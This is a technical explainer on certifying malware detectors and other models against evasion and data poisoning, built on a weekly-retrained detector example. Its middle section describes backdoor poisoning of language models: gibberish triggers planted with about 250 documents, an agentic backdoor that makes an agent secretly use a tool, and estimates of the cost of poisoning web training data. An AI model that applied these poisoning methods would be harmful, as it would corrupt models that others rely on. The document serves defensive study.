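Huang and colleagues write that malware detectors typically aim for a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to 1%. If 25,000 of the weekly detector's 50,000 files are benign, a 0.5% rate means 125 false alarms a week, while the company's 0.1% limit allows 25. Random deletion has operated at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, but its certificate covers too few bytes to guarantee protection against most of the attacks tested.

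The published results for window voting are accuracy figures. If the network with 96.5% accuracy were equally accurate on malicious and benign files, its false-alarm rate would be about 3.5%, or 875 files a week. The company could reduce this by requiring more votes before it flags a file, but the certificate would then cover smaller overwrites. In the example with 70 malicious votes out of 100, requiring 60 votes would cut the largest certified overwrite from 9,728 bytes to 4,608.

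Monotone detectors have the best evidence of practical use, but only as a supplement to ordinary detectors. Microsoft acknowledges that its monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the monotone models blocks malware that the other models would have missed. Microsoft does not give that model's false-alarm rate.

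The combined system keeps the guarantee if an alarm from the monotone detector is enough to block a file, because added content cannot reverse that decision. Microsoft instead feeds the scores of all its classifiers into another model, which could let a low score from an ordinary classifier outweigh a monotone alarm. But if any alarm from the monotone detector blocks a file, every false alarm blocks a legitimate one. A company should therefore first set that detector's threshold on recent benign files, then measure how much malware it still catches.

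## Limiting what poisoned training data can change

The certificates so far limit what an attacker can achieve by changing a trained model's input. A poisoning certificate limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the training data. In the weekly detector, for example, an attacker may also have written 1,000 of the 50,000 training files. The methods below assume that the attacker finishes before training starts, so they don't cover attackers who watch the model learn and adjust their files. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) examine that case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*.

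### Partition voting

The standard method trains many models on separate pieces of the data, so that each hostile file can reach only one of them. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced it in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Assign every training file to one of k groups by a fixed rule that uses only the file itself. For example, turn its contents into a large whole number, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number.
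2. Train one model on each group. The same files must always produce the same model, so the program sorts them first and fixes the seed of its random numbers.
3. Give a new file to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training file changes one group, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result therefore survives

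r = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals. Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if it loses them.

Suppose the company splits its 50,000 files into 250 groups of about 200, and the models vote 160 to 90 that a new file is malicious. If 35 hostile files each flip one model's vote, the result is a 125 to 125 tie. The verdict therefore survives 35 hostile files if ties count as malicious, and 34 if they count as benign.

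How the attacker designs the files doesn't matter, because the proof already assumes that each one can fully control a model. The proof also covers backdoors. The company counts the votes on the triggered file itself, and a large enough lead shows that the planted training files did not change the verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects the company only if the trigger would fail against models trained on clean data. Replacing a training file counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new file may land in a different group.

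### What surviving 1,000 files would take

The assumed attacker has 1,000 files, not 35. The winner's lead in votes can never exceed the number of models, so a vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 hostile files, or 125 files with 250 models. Withstanding 1,000 hostile files takes at least 2,000 groups, or 2,001 if ties go against the winner. Each model would then learn from about 25 files, and all the models would have to agree. If the vote split 80% to 20%, the company would need 3,334 groups of about 15 files each.

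Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. If that share is p, the average group can hold at most 1/(2p) files, however many files the company trains on. The limit is 25 files at 2% and 500 at 0.1%.

Levine and Feizi's results on standard image datasets show the drawbacks of small groups. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The fifth column gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test images still have a correct, certified label. The times assume that one graphics processor trains the models one after another.

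| Pictures | Groups (pictures in each) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 (50) | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 (20) | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (1,000) | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 (200) | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (50) | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

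The MNIST models, trained on 20 digits each, were wrong about half the time, but their errors were spread over the nine other digits, so the vote was still usually right. A malware detector has only two labels, so a model that is wrong half the time is no better than chance, and neither is a vote among such models. Even on MNIST's easy images, 509 changes are only 0.8% of the training set, less than half the share in the malware example. On CIFAR-10, the best result was nine changes in 50,000 training images.

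The same problem arises with other kinds of data, including networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), when attackers can poison both labels and links, the data support only about 10 groups, which leaves hardly any certified accuracy against even one hostile change.

The company can improve on these figures if it has data that the attacker cannot alter, such as older files that analysts have checked. The proof requires separate groups only for untrusted files, so every model could also train on all the checked ones. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that instead uses each sample in several models according to a fixed pattern, which gives somewhat larger certificates.

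*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to get an answer right, a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The practical way to improve robustness would then be to find models that can learn from very few samples.

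Using fewer groups keeps the models accurate but weakens the guarantee. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests several defences against a poisoning attack on malware detectors. The attack exploits differences between what antivirus engines and the detectors consider malicious. When 13 engines supplied the labels and no defence was used, it succeeded on an average of 92% of its target files. In most combinations of detector and defence, the defence barely reduced the attack's success. One defence was partition voting with five groups. Five models can certify a verdict against at most two hostile files, so these results do not contradict the proof.

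### When the attacker can change only labels

The ordinary certificate for partition voting assumes that one poisoned sample can change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change. Suppose ten models vote 6 to 4, the winner also wins ties, and each model changes its vote only after 40 of its training labels are changed. The ordinary certificate guarantees the result against only one changed label. But an attacker has to change two models' votes, which takes 80 changed labels, so the result is safe against up to 79.

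With very wide networks on CIFAR-10, this method certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels using 10 groups, compared with 173 using 1,000 groups. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because Levine and Feizi had already reached a median of 392 changed labels on the same pictures, with 1,000 groups and 89% accuracy. They did this by letting all the models share features learned from the unlabelled pictures. The newer certificate is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real networks only approach that case as they get wider. Neither result covers the weekly detector, because its attacker writes the files but cannot set their labels.

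### Bounding every model that training could produce

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) train one model instead of a large ensemble and calculate a range that each of its parameters will stay within, whatever the attacker does.

Training takes many small steps. In each one, the algorithm takes a batch of samples, works out how each sample would adjust the parameters, and applies the average adjustment. The certificate adds three operations:

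1. Clip each sample's adjustment, so that no sample can pull a parameter further than a set limit.
2. Calculate the largest and smallest average adjustment that an attacker controlling n samples in the batch could cause, for every parameter value reachable so far.
3. Widen each parameter's range accordingly.

After the last step, interval bounds like those used for altered inputs show whether any parameters within the ranges would change a given prediction.

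For example, with a batch of 100 samples, a clipping limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1, an attacker who controls two samples can move each one's adjustment by at most 2, say from −1 to 1. This shifts the average by at most 0.04 and the parameter by at most 0.004. Over 100 steps, the shifts can add up to 0.4. The calculated range grows faster than this because each later adjustment depends on parameters that are already uncertain.

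This method takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything unless the batches are large and training is short. It also works better with two labels than with many, which suits a malware detector. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a small network that detects disease in eye scans, using batches of 6,000. They could guarantee that fine-tuning would still improve accuracy with up to about 600 wrong labels in each batch. On MNIST, however, partition voting with 3,000 models gave better certificates against changed labels at every attack size.

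The budget applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. If the weekly detector trains on ten batches of 5,000 files, the 1,000 hostile files average 100 per batch. A random order will almost certainly put more than 100 in at least one batch, but a budget of about 140 hostile files per batch would nearly always be enough, as long as the attacker cannot predict the order.

Follow-up work tries to tighten these ranges. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) try more precise calculations in *Abstract Gradient Training*, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for unmodified training. Exact methods can require a lot of computation. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier one for changed labels was practical only for a few hundred training samples.

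### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. The same limit applies to a hostile sample. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one sample and any set S of possible results,

P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S) + δ.

If δ is 0, changing r samples can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(rε). Suppose 99% of the models that random training could produce call a file malicious. The verdict changes only if the other 1% grows to at least 50%, so it cannot change while 0.01 × e^(rε) is below 0.5, or equivalently while r is below 3.9/ε. With ε = 1, the certificate covers up to three changed files. Covering 1,000 would require an ε below 0.004, and each file would then have almost no influence on the model.

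The usual training method, DP-SGD, clips each sample's adjustment to the model and adds Gaussian noise to the total. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates DP-SGD's protection more precisely, without reducing it to a single ε and δ. It also corrects an earlier certificate that didn't account for how the influence of hostile samples on each training step grows with their number.

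The experiments trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, for eight passes through CIFAR-10. At those noise settings, DP-SGD behaves much like the Gaussian noise in randomized smoothing. By a similar formula, it can withstand about 21 × Φ⁻¹(p) added or removed samples, where p is the share of trained models that agree. Estimating p requires training many models. If the company trained 1,000 models and they all agreed, the lower bound on p would be 0.993, as it was for 1,000 noisy copies of a picture, and the certificate would cover about 51 samples. Partition voting with 100 groups can cover 50, and each of its models trains on only a hundredth of the data. To cover 1,000 samples, DP-SGD would need about 19 times as much noise, which would probably prevent the model from learning much.

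The same framework can combine partition voting with noise on the input to certify both parts of a backdoor attack together. Suppose 100 models vote on noisy copies of an input with σ = 0.5, and 90% of the votes agree. Without poisoning, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.64. Ten hostile training samples can corrupt at most ten models. If those ten all voted for the winner, about 89% of the other models' votes are also for it, and the winner's votes from those other models must make up more than half of all votes. The radius falls to 0.54, so the certificate covers ten hostile training samples plus any change to the input smaller than that.

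### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the attacker's share of the training data is the wrong measure of poisoning attacks on language models, although researchers have often used it. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text.

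The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models, using 100, 250 or 500 such documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

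The same pattern appeared in experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

A later experiment supports the main finding but not the number 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a software tool. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the required number stays constant.

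Anthropic describes the backdoors in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as simple and says they trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of these backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors through three stages of that later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, but reports only one run per setting at its lowest poisoning rates.

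### Why a percentage is a poor budget

Defining an attacker's budget as a fixed percentage of the training data can be badly inaccurate. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 2% of the training text would be more than 5 billion tokens, while the successful attack used 420,000. Doubling the clean data would halve the attacker's share without making the attack noticeably harder. The budget should therefore be stated as a number of samples, as in the weekly detector's requirement.

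A fixed number of hostile files helps a defender who uses partition voting. If the attacker can supply only 1,000 files in a year, and the company trains on all 2.6 million files from that year, 2,000 groups would have 1,300 files each instead of 25. The experiments with a constant number of hostile files involved only language models, so the company should run the same test on its own detector, keeping the number of hostile files fixed while adding clean ones.

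Partition voting is impractical for the language models themselves. Certifying even one yes-or-no answer against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models. Each would train on 520 million of the 260 billion tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Provenance and filtering

Companies more often try to keep hostile data out by tracking provenance (where each sample came from and whether it has changed since) and filtering out samples that look suspicious. Both methods need far less computing than training thousands of models, but neither proves that the remaining data are harmless.

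Provenance works well against some attacks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, for about $60. Such datasets list the images' web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images hosted there. If the dataset also includes a digital fingerprint of each image, a program can check downloaded images against the fingerprints and reject any that have changed. This doesn't help if an image was already malicious when its fingerprint was recorded.

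Filters have trouble detecting poisoned samples that look normal. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes anomaly detection as a first line of defence that is largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and poisoned samples with correct labels, like those in the malware example. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive both filtering and a defence that uses another language model to rewrite every training answer. Some of the tests even gave the defender the exact method and target of the attack.

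Web filters discard most hostile text along with most other text, but an attacker can compensate by posting more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a language model's training data. An attacker would therefore need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automated posting.

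Unlike a company that collects web text, the weekly detector's company can find out who submitted each file, which could make a certificate more practical. Suppose the company accepts at most 50 files a week from each submitter and groups them by submitter instead of by content. An attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 1,000 files, and those accounts could affect at most 20 of the 250 models. The verdict of 160 to 90 would survive, and each group would have about 200 files instead of 25. But an attacker with 36 accounts could overturn the verdict, so the certificate relies on the company's identity checks.

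## What can be proved about a model attacked while it keeps learning

If the detector is trained from scratch every week, and its 50,000 training files do not depend on any earlier model, each retraining is a separate problem. A certificate for a fixed dataset still works, because it covers every choice of 1,000 hostile files, including choices based on last week's model. The certificate is no longer enough when one week's result affects the next, such as when the company continues training from last week's parameters or uses last week's model to decide which new files look normal enough to learn from. A hostile file can then keep influencing the detector after the company has deleted it.

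### What an attacker gains from watching

An attacker who sees each new version of a model can check how well the last batch of poisoned data worked and use the result to design the next. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), Wang and Chaudhuri began a systematic study of such attacks on online learning, where a model updates as data arrive in a stream.

*Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats the attack as an optimal control problem, in which the attacker steers the model's parameters towards a target through a series of poisoned samples. Two attack algorithms, one that plans ahead and one that learns by trial and error, came close to the best possible result in experiments. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that planning is difficult because the attacker has to predict both the future data and the future states of the model, including the effects of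 the poison.

A guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who plans perfectly. For a very simple learner, proving one takes only a few lines of algebra.

### How far an attacker can move an average

Suppose a detector of unusual files stores only a centre, the average position of the normal files it has seen. It flags any file whose features are further than r from the centre and learns only from files it does not flag. An attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious file that lies just outside this limit.

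The detector would reject hostile training files placed far from the centre, so the best place for them is exactly at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the malicious file. As the centre moves that way, so does the edge, and the next hostile files can go a little further.

Let ε be the hostile share of the training files. Measure positions along the line from the original centre towards the malicious file, so that the honest files average 0. Once the centre has shifted by D, the hostile files are at D + r, and the new average is

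(1 − ε) × 0 + ε(D + r).

The shift stops growing when the new average equals the old one. Then D = ε(D + r), which gives

D = εr/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.02 and r = 5, the shift is 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10. If the detector recalculates its centre from each week's files, the shift is 0.1 after one week, 0.02 × 5.1 = 0.102 after two, and 0.10204 after three, with almost no increase after that.

An attacker who prepared all the hostile files in advance, at the edge of the original region, would achieve a shift of εr = 0.1. An attacker who watches the model therefore does only 2% more damage when supplying 2% of the files, but twice as much at 50% and ten times as much at 90%.

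Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this limit for a detector that updates after every accepted point and calculated how quickly the attacker approaches it. With a memory of 50,000 points, the expected shift reaches 62% of the limit after 50,000 new points and 99% after 250,000.

The proof assumes that the average of the honest data stays fixed, but companies retrain because their data change. If the honest average moves to m, the same algebra gives a centre at m + εr/(1 − ε). The attacker's contribution is no larger than before, as long as the detector still accepts the honest files.

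### Two ways the limit can fail

If the attacker supplies all the data, ε is 1 and the formula divides by zero. With no legitimate points to pull the centre back, each hostile point moves it another r/n, where n is the number of points in memory. After i hostile points the centre has moved i/n times the radius r, and it can keep moving without limit. With a memory of 50,000 points, moving the centre three radii takes 150,000 hostile points.

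Keeping every point the detector has seen makes the attack much slower, because each new point then has less effect. The shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so three radii would take about 954,000 points. But the detector would also be slow to adapt to genuine changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the most similar old point with each new one, to preserve variety in memory. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of hostile points, and with many features this rule was even less secure than simple averaging.

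The limit can also fail when the attacker supplies only 2% of the files, if the moving centre causes the detector to reject honest ones. In an extreme case, there are 49,000 honest files, half at −4.95 and half at +4.95, all within 5 of the original centre. Each week the attacker adds 1,000 files at the edge.

| Week | Centre at the start | Honest files accepted | Centre at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
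| 1 | 0 | 49,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 24,500 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 24,500 | 5.15 |

The shift of 0.10 in the first week puts the files at −4.95 just outside the limit. The remaining honest files then pull the centre towards the attacker's side and do far more damage than the hostile files.

An operator would notice this, because half of the honest files suddenly trigger alarms. Kloft and Laskov turned that observation into a second theorem. Suppose the company stops updating and restores a safe version whenever the detector flags more than a share a of honest files. The expected shift can then never exceed

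r × (ε + a(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − a)).

With ε = 0.02, r = 5 and a = 0.5%, the limit is 0.13, not much worse than the original 0.10. If the company tolerated false alarms on 10% of honest files, the limit would be 0.67. This requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the rate.

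The company should also set the radius r by hand. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) keep r fixed because attackers could also poison a radius that the detector learned.

### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 real requests to web servers and 69 attacks of 20 types, which they generated with the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests.

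When the attacker controlled all new traffic, the poisoning worked for every type of attack. The detector started with 250 requests, and the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of that number, or about 88 requests.

They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need to control if honest requests kept arriving. An attack that lies d radii outside the limit needs a shift of at least d radii, and solving the drift formula for the attacker's share gives d/(1 + d). The 20 types of attack lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside, so the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic.

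A simulation tested the prediction that an attacker must control 15.2% of the traffic to hide the hardest type of attack, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft's web server. The poisoning failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This agreement is impressive for a worst-case formula, but the check is reported for only one of the 20 attack types.

An attacker with 2% of the traffic could not have hidden any of these attacks by poisoning alone. But 2% is enough to hide anything within 0.02 radii of the limit, and a malware writer can also edit the malicious file to bring it closer to the limit. The company should therefore consider the poisoning and evasion budgets together.

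### Changes too small to notice in one round

Rejecting distant points does not stop hostile points that fall inside the limit. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies this problem in distributed training, where many participants suggest changes to a shared model and a server combines them. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

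Servers often combine the suggestions with a median or a similar rule, so that a few extreme values have little effect. Attackers can get around this by adding a small bias in each round that looks like ordinary variation between honest participants. These biases add up over many rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that does not track participants from one round to the next. For any such rule, there is a learning problem on which an error remains however long training continues. The error is at least proportional to the share of hostile participants multiplied by the variance of the honest participants' suggestions.

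Their remedy is to average each participant's suggestions over time before combining them. Suppose honest suggestions vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 1, and a hostile participant always adds 0.2. In one round, nobody could distinguish the bias from chance. Over 400 independent rounds, the standard deviation of a participant's average falls to 0.05, so a bias of 0.2 stands out.

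This works only if participants keep the same identity. If a different group can be hostile each round, the proof applies to all algorithms, including those that keep records. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) likewise concludes that fixed identities may be necessary. For the weekly detector, this is another reason to verify who submits files.

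Median-like rules can also do harm without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which half the examples were of one digit, a quarter of another, and so on. With each of three such rules, the model learned only the two most common digits. A malware detector could ignore examples of a new malware family in the same way.

### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

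The drift formula applies to one simple learner and one attack strategy. Bose and colleagues developed a more general method, partly because companies now update language models using ratings from users they cannot vet. Their method gives an upper limit on the damage from any strategy, including those that depend on everything the attacker has observed so far.

The attack can be modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

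- The state is the model's current parameters, θ.
- The action is the hostile sample, z, that the attacker has ready.
- At each update, the learner receives the hostile sample with probability ε and an honest one otherwise. It then moves to new parameters, θ′.
- The attacker's reward is the current model's loss, ℓ(θ).

The attacker wants the highest possible average loss over the long run. Nobody can try every strategy, but duality, a technique from optimization, makes that unnecessary. Choose any function λ that assigns a number to each possible model. For every strategy,

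long-run average loss ≤ the maximum over θ and z of [ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ)],

where E means the expected value.

The inequality works because the changes in λ add up to its final value minus its initial value. If λ stays within fixed limits, its average change per update approaches zero, so adding these changes to the losses does not affect the long-run average loss. That average therefore cannot exceed the largest value the bracket can take. A poor choice of λ gives a loose bound that is still valid, and a computer can search for a better choice.

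The drifting average shows how this works. Let θ be the shift of the centre, and count the shift itself as the loss. Each new sample pulls the centre a fraction η of the way towards it. Honest samples average 0 and a hostile one is at most θ + r, so the expected change in θ is at most −ηθ + ηε(θ + r). Choose λ(θ) = θ/(η(1 − ε)). The bracket is then at most

θ + (−θ(1 − ε) + εr)/(1 − ε) = εr/(1 − ε).

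This is the earlier limit, now proved for every strategy. In Bose and colleagues' version, hostile samples must come from a region that does not move with the centre, and the limit on the shift would be εr.

### Using the certificate to choose settings

A learner's settings affect how vulnerable it is. A high learning rate, for example, lets each sample move the model further. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimize

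normal loss + κ × certified loss under attack,

where κ sets how much weight to give to attacks. The calculation needs honest data, which a company does not have for a stream that has yet to arrive. They therefore tune the settings on similar problems. For handwritten digits, they used pairs such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then tested the learner on telling 1 from 7.

They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and regularization, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, with 1% to 5% of the data hostile. They tested on pictures of digits and clothing, and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Three kinds of attack all caused less loss than the certificate allowed, which is consistent with the certificate being valid. They also tested a model that predicts how people would score a language model's answers for helpfulness and correctness. For that model, settings with a poor certificate also did worse under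 actual attacks, so the certificate was a useful guide for choosing settings.

The tests on estimating an average with 20 features are less convincing. Bose and colleagues report that adding random noise to each update made the learner much more accurate under attack. That cannot be true against the strongest attacker in their threat model. This attacker sees every update and can work out where the model would have been without the noise. It could then repeat the attack that works best without noise, causing the same error as before plus the error from the noise.

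The guarantee also differs from partition voting's in that it limits the average loss rather than covering the prediction for a particular file. For the classifiers, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most 10% of answers are wrong over the long run. The detector could still do much worse in some weeks, because a long-run average of 0.1 allows the loss to exceed 0.5 in up to a fifth of the updates.

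So far, Bose and colleagues can calculate useful limits only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. In the image tests, a fixed neural network first reduced each picture to 30 numbers, and only the linear classifier kept learning. A company could do the same with its detector, but the certificate would not cover poisoned data used to train the fixed network. The researchers leave deep networks that keep learning for future work.

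### When no guarantee of convergence is possible

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when a model can still converge, meaning its error shrinks to zero despite the poison. They focused on regularization-based continual learning, which trains on one batch of data, or task, at a time. Each update balances the error on the new task against a penalty for moving away from the previous model. In the malware example, each week's files would be one task.

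They classify attacks in three ways:

- **Frequency:** a frequent attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks. An infrequent one poisons only a limited number, however long learning continues.
- **Size:** the budget for each attack is unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks. Otherwise it is bounded.
- **Pattern:** a shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction. A non-shifted attack adds disturbances that average out to zero.

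| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Can the model converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check that detects poisoned tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

The proof for frequent, shifted attacks needs only a model that learns one number. Suppose the correct value is 10, the model starts at 0, and each task provides one measurement. The attacker adds 1 to every measurement, so the model always sees 11. If each update moves the model halfway to the new measurement, it goes to 5.5, 8.25, 9.63 and so on toward 11. A stronger penalty slows this down, but prevents it only if the penalty is so strong that part of the model's starting error never disappears, and then the model would not reach 10 even without an attacker.

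In this example, the poisoned measurements look exactly as honest ones would if the correct value were 11. No algorithm given only these data could distinguish the two cases, whether or not it uses regularization.

Frequent, unbounded attacks can prevent convergence even if they average out to zero. Averaging T measurements divides the variance of the noise by T at best. If the attacker adds noise with a variance of 100 to each of 100 tasks, or 1,000 to each of 1,000 tasks, the average still has a variance of at least 1.

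The weekly detector's attacker belongs in the first row of the table because they poison part of every week's data in a chosen direction. This is consistent with the drift formula, where the error also never disappears but stays at about 0.10. A company can often tolerate a small permanent error if it has a proof of how large the error can get.

### Two defences and their assumptions

If attacks are infrequent, the natural defence is to detect the poisoned tasks and discard them. However, a large update doesn't reliably identify a poisoned task, because a clean task can also cause one by correcting damage from an earlier poisoned task.

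Hu and Duan resolve this by comparing two consecutive updates to cancel out the effect of all earlier tasks. For example, suppose a model starts at 10 and always moves halfway to the new measurement. A poisoned task moves it to 14, and an honest one then moves it back to 12. Because the company knows the model moves halfway each time, it can work out that the first task's measurement was 18 (10 + 2 × 4) and the second's was 10 (14 − 2 × 2). The difference of 8 is suspicious whatever happened before. The company cannot be sure which task was hostile, so it discards both and goes back to the model at 10.

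If the attacker shifts every task by the same amount, there is no difference to find, so this defence cannot help with the first row of the table.

If K of T tasks are poisoned, the proved upper limit on the model's squared error is proportional to K²/T, so with K fixed, ten times as many tasks reduce the limit to a tenth. The proof assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only labels, and a correct answer that stays the same throughout. A neural malware detector meets none of these assumptions, because the model is not linear, the attacker writes files but cannot label them, and the malware keeps changing.

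The other defence is for frequent, bounded attacks that average out to zero. The attacker gains most by disturbing the features the model is most sensitive to, so the defence adjusts the penalty to reduce their influence. An existing method, EWC, also converges under such attacks. The proved error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the new method is better by a constant factor. Hu and Duan prove that advantage only for a special case where the vulnerable features stay the same over time.

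They tested the detection method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories. They split each dataset into 100 tasks and poisoned ten at random. The CIFAR-10 network learned from scratch, while for CIFAR-100 only the last layer of a pretrained network kept learning. The method found every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of an unattacked model, but it also looked stable under attack without the defence, so a company that monitored only accuracy could have missed the poisoning.

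The experiments flagged a task when its score was much higher than the recent average, instead of using the threshold from the proof. An attacker who increased the poison gradually might raise that average and avoid detection. The experiments did not test this, because they poisoned ten tasks at random.

Hu and Duan also compared their defences with iCaRL, which stores examples from earlier tasks and trains on them again. When attacks were infrequent, iCaRL did better than EWC because the stored clean examples limited how much the model changed. Under frequent attacks, it did significantly worse than the regularization-based methods. The proofs do not cover methods that retrain on stored examples, so a company that retrains on a mixture of old and new files cannot rely on them.

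### What a designer has to limit

For a learner that tracks an average, limiting only one thing is not enough:

- **Only the size of accepted changes:** an attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre as far as they like, one small step at a time.
- **Only the attacker's share:** a single hostile file among 50,000, at a distance of 5 million, moves the average by 100.
- **Only the frequency:** one sufficiently large attack can do any amount of damage before honest data begin to repair it.

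Limiting both the attacker's share of the files and the radius r guarantees a limit on the shift, as long as the detector keeps accepting nearly all honest files. A larger share requires a smaller radius. To keep the shift below 0.1, r can be at most 4.9 if the attacker supplies 2% of the files, but only 0.9 if the attacker supplies 10%. The smaller radius would probably reject many honest files, so a company that cannot control who submits data may have no workable setting.

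Limiting how often an attacker can poison the data helps when the size of each attack is also limited or attacks can be reliably detected. Suppose a model moves halfway to each week's value, and one poisoned week is off by 5. The model shifts by 2.5, and after nine honest weeks less than 0.005 of that shift remains. If every week is poisoned, there are no honest weeks to shrink the error.

A company can enforce the limit on size in its own code, and the limit on share if it verifies who submits files. It has much less control over frequency because the attacker decides when to attack. So a guarantee that depends on attacks being rare is the hardest to justify for a system that accepts files from strangers every week.

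## Retraining a deployed model without letting attackers steer it

A malware detector misses more and more new malware unless it is retrained, but retraining lets attackers influence what it learns. The mathematical bounds on that influence cover only simple learners, so a company that uses a neural network has to rely mainly on a careful update procedure.

### How fast a detector decays

In TESSERACT (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues set out to remove the bias of tests that mix old and new files. They kept the files in time order and used a realistic share of malware in the test. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues still use TESSERACT's 237,042 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and its three-month time windows in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025).

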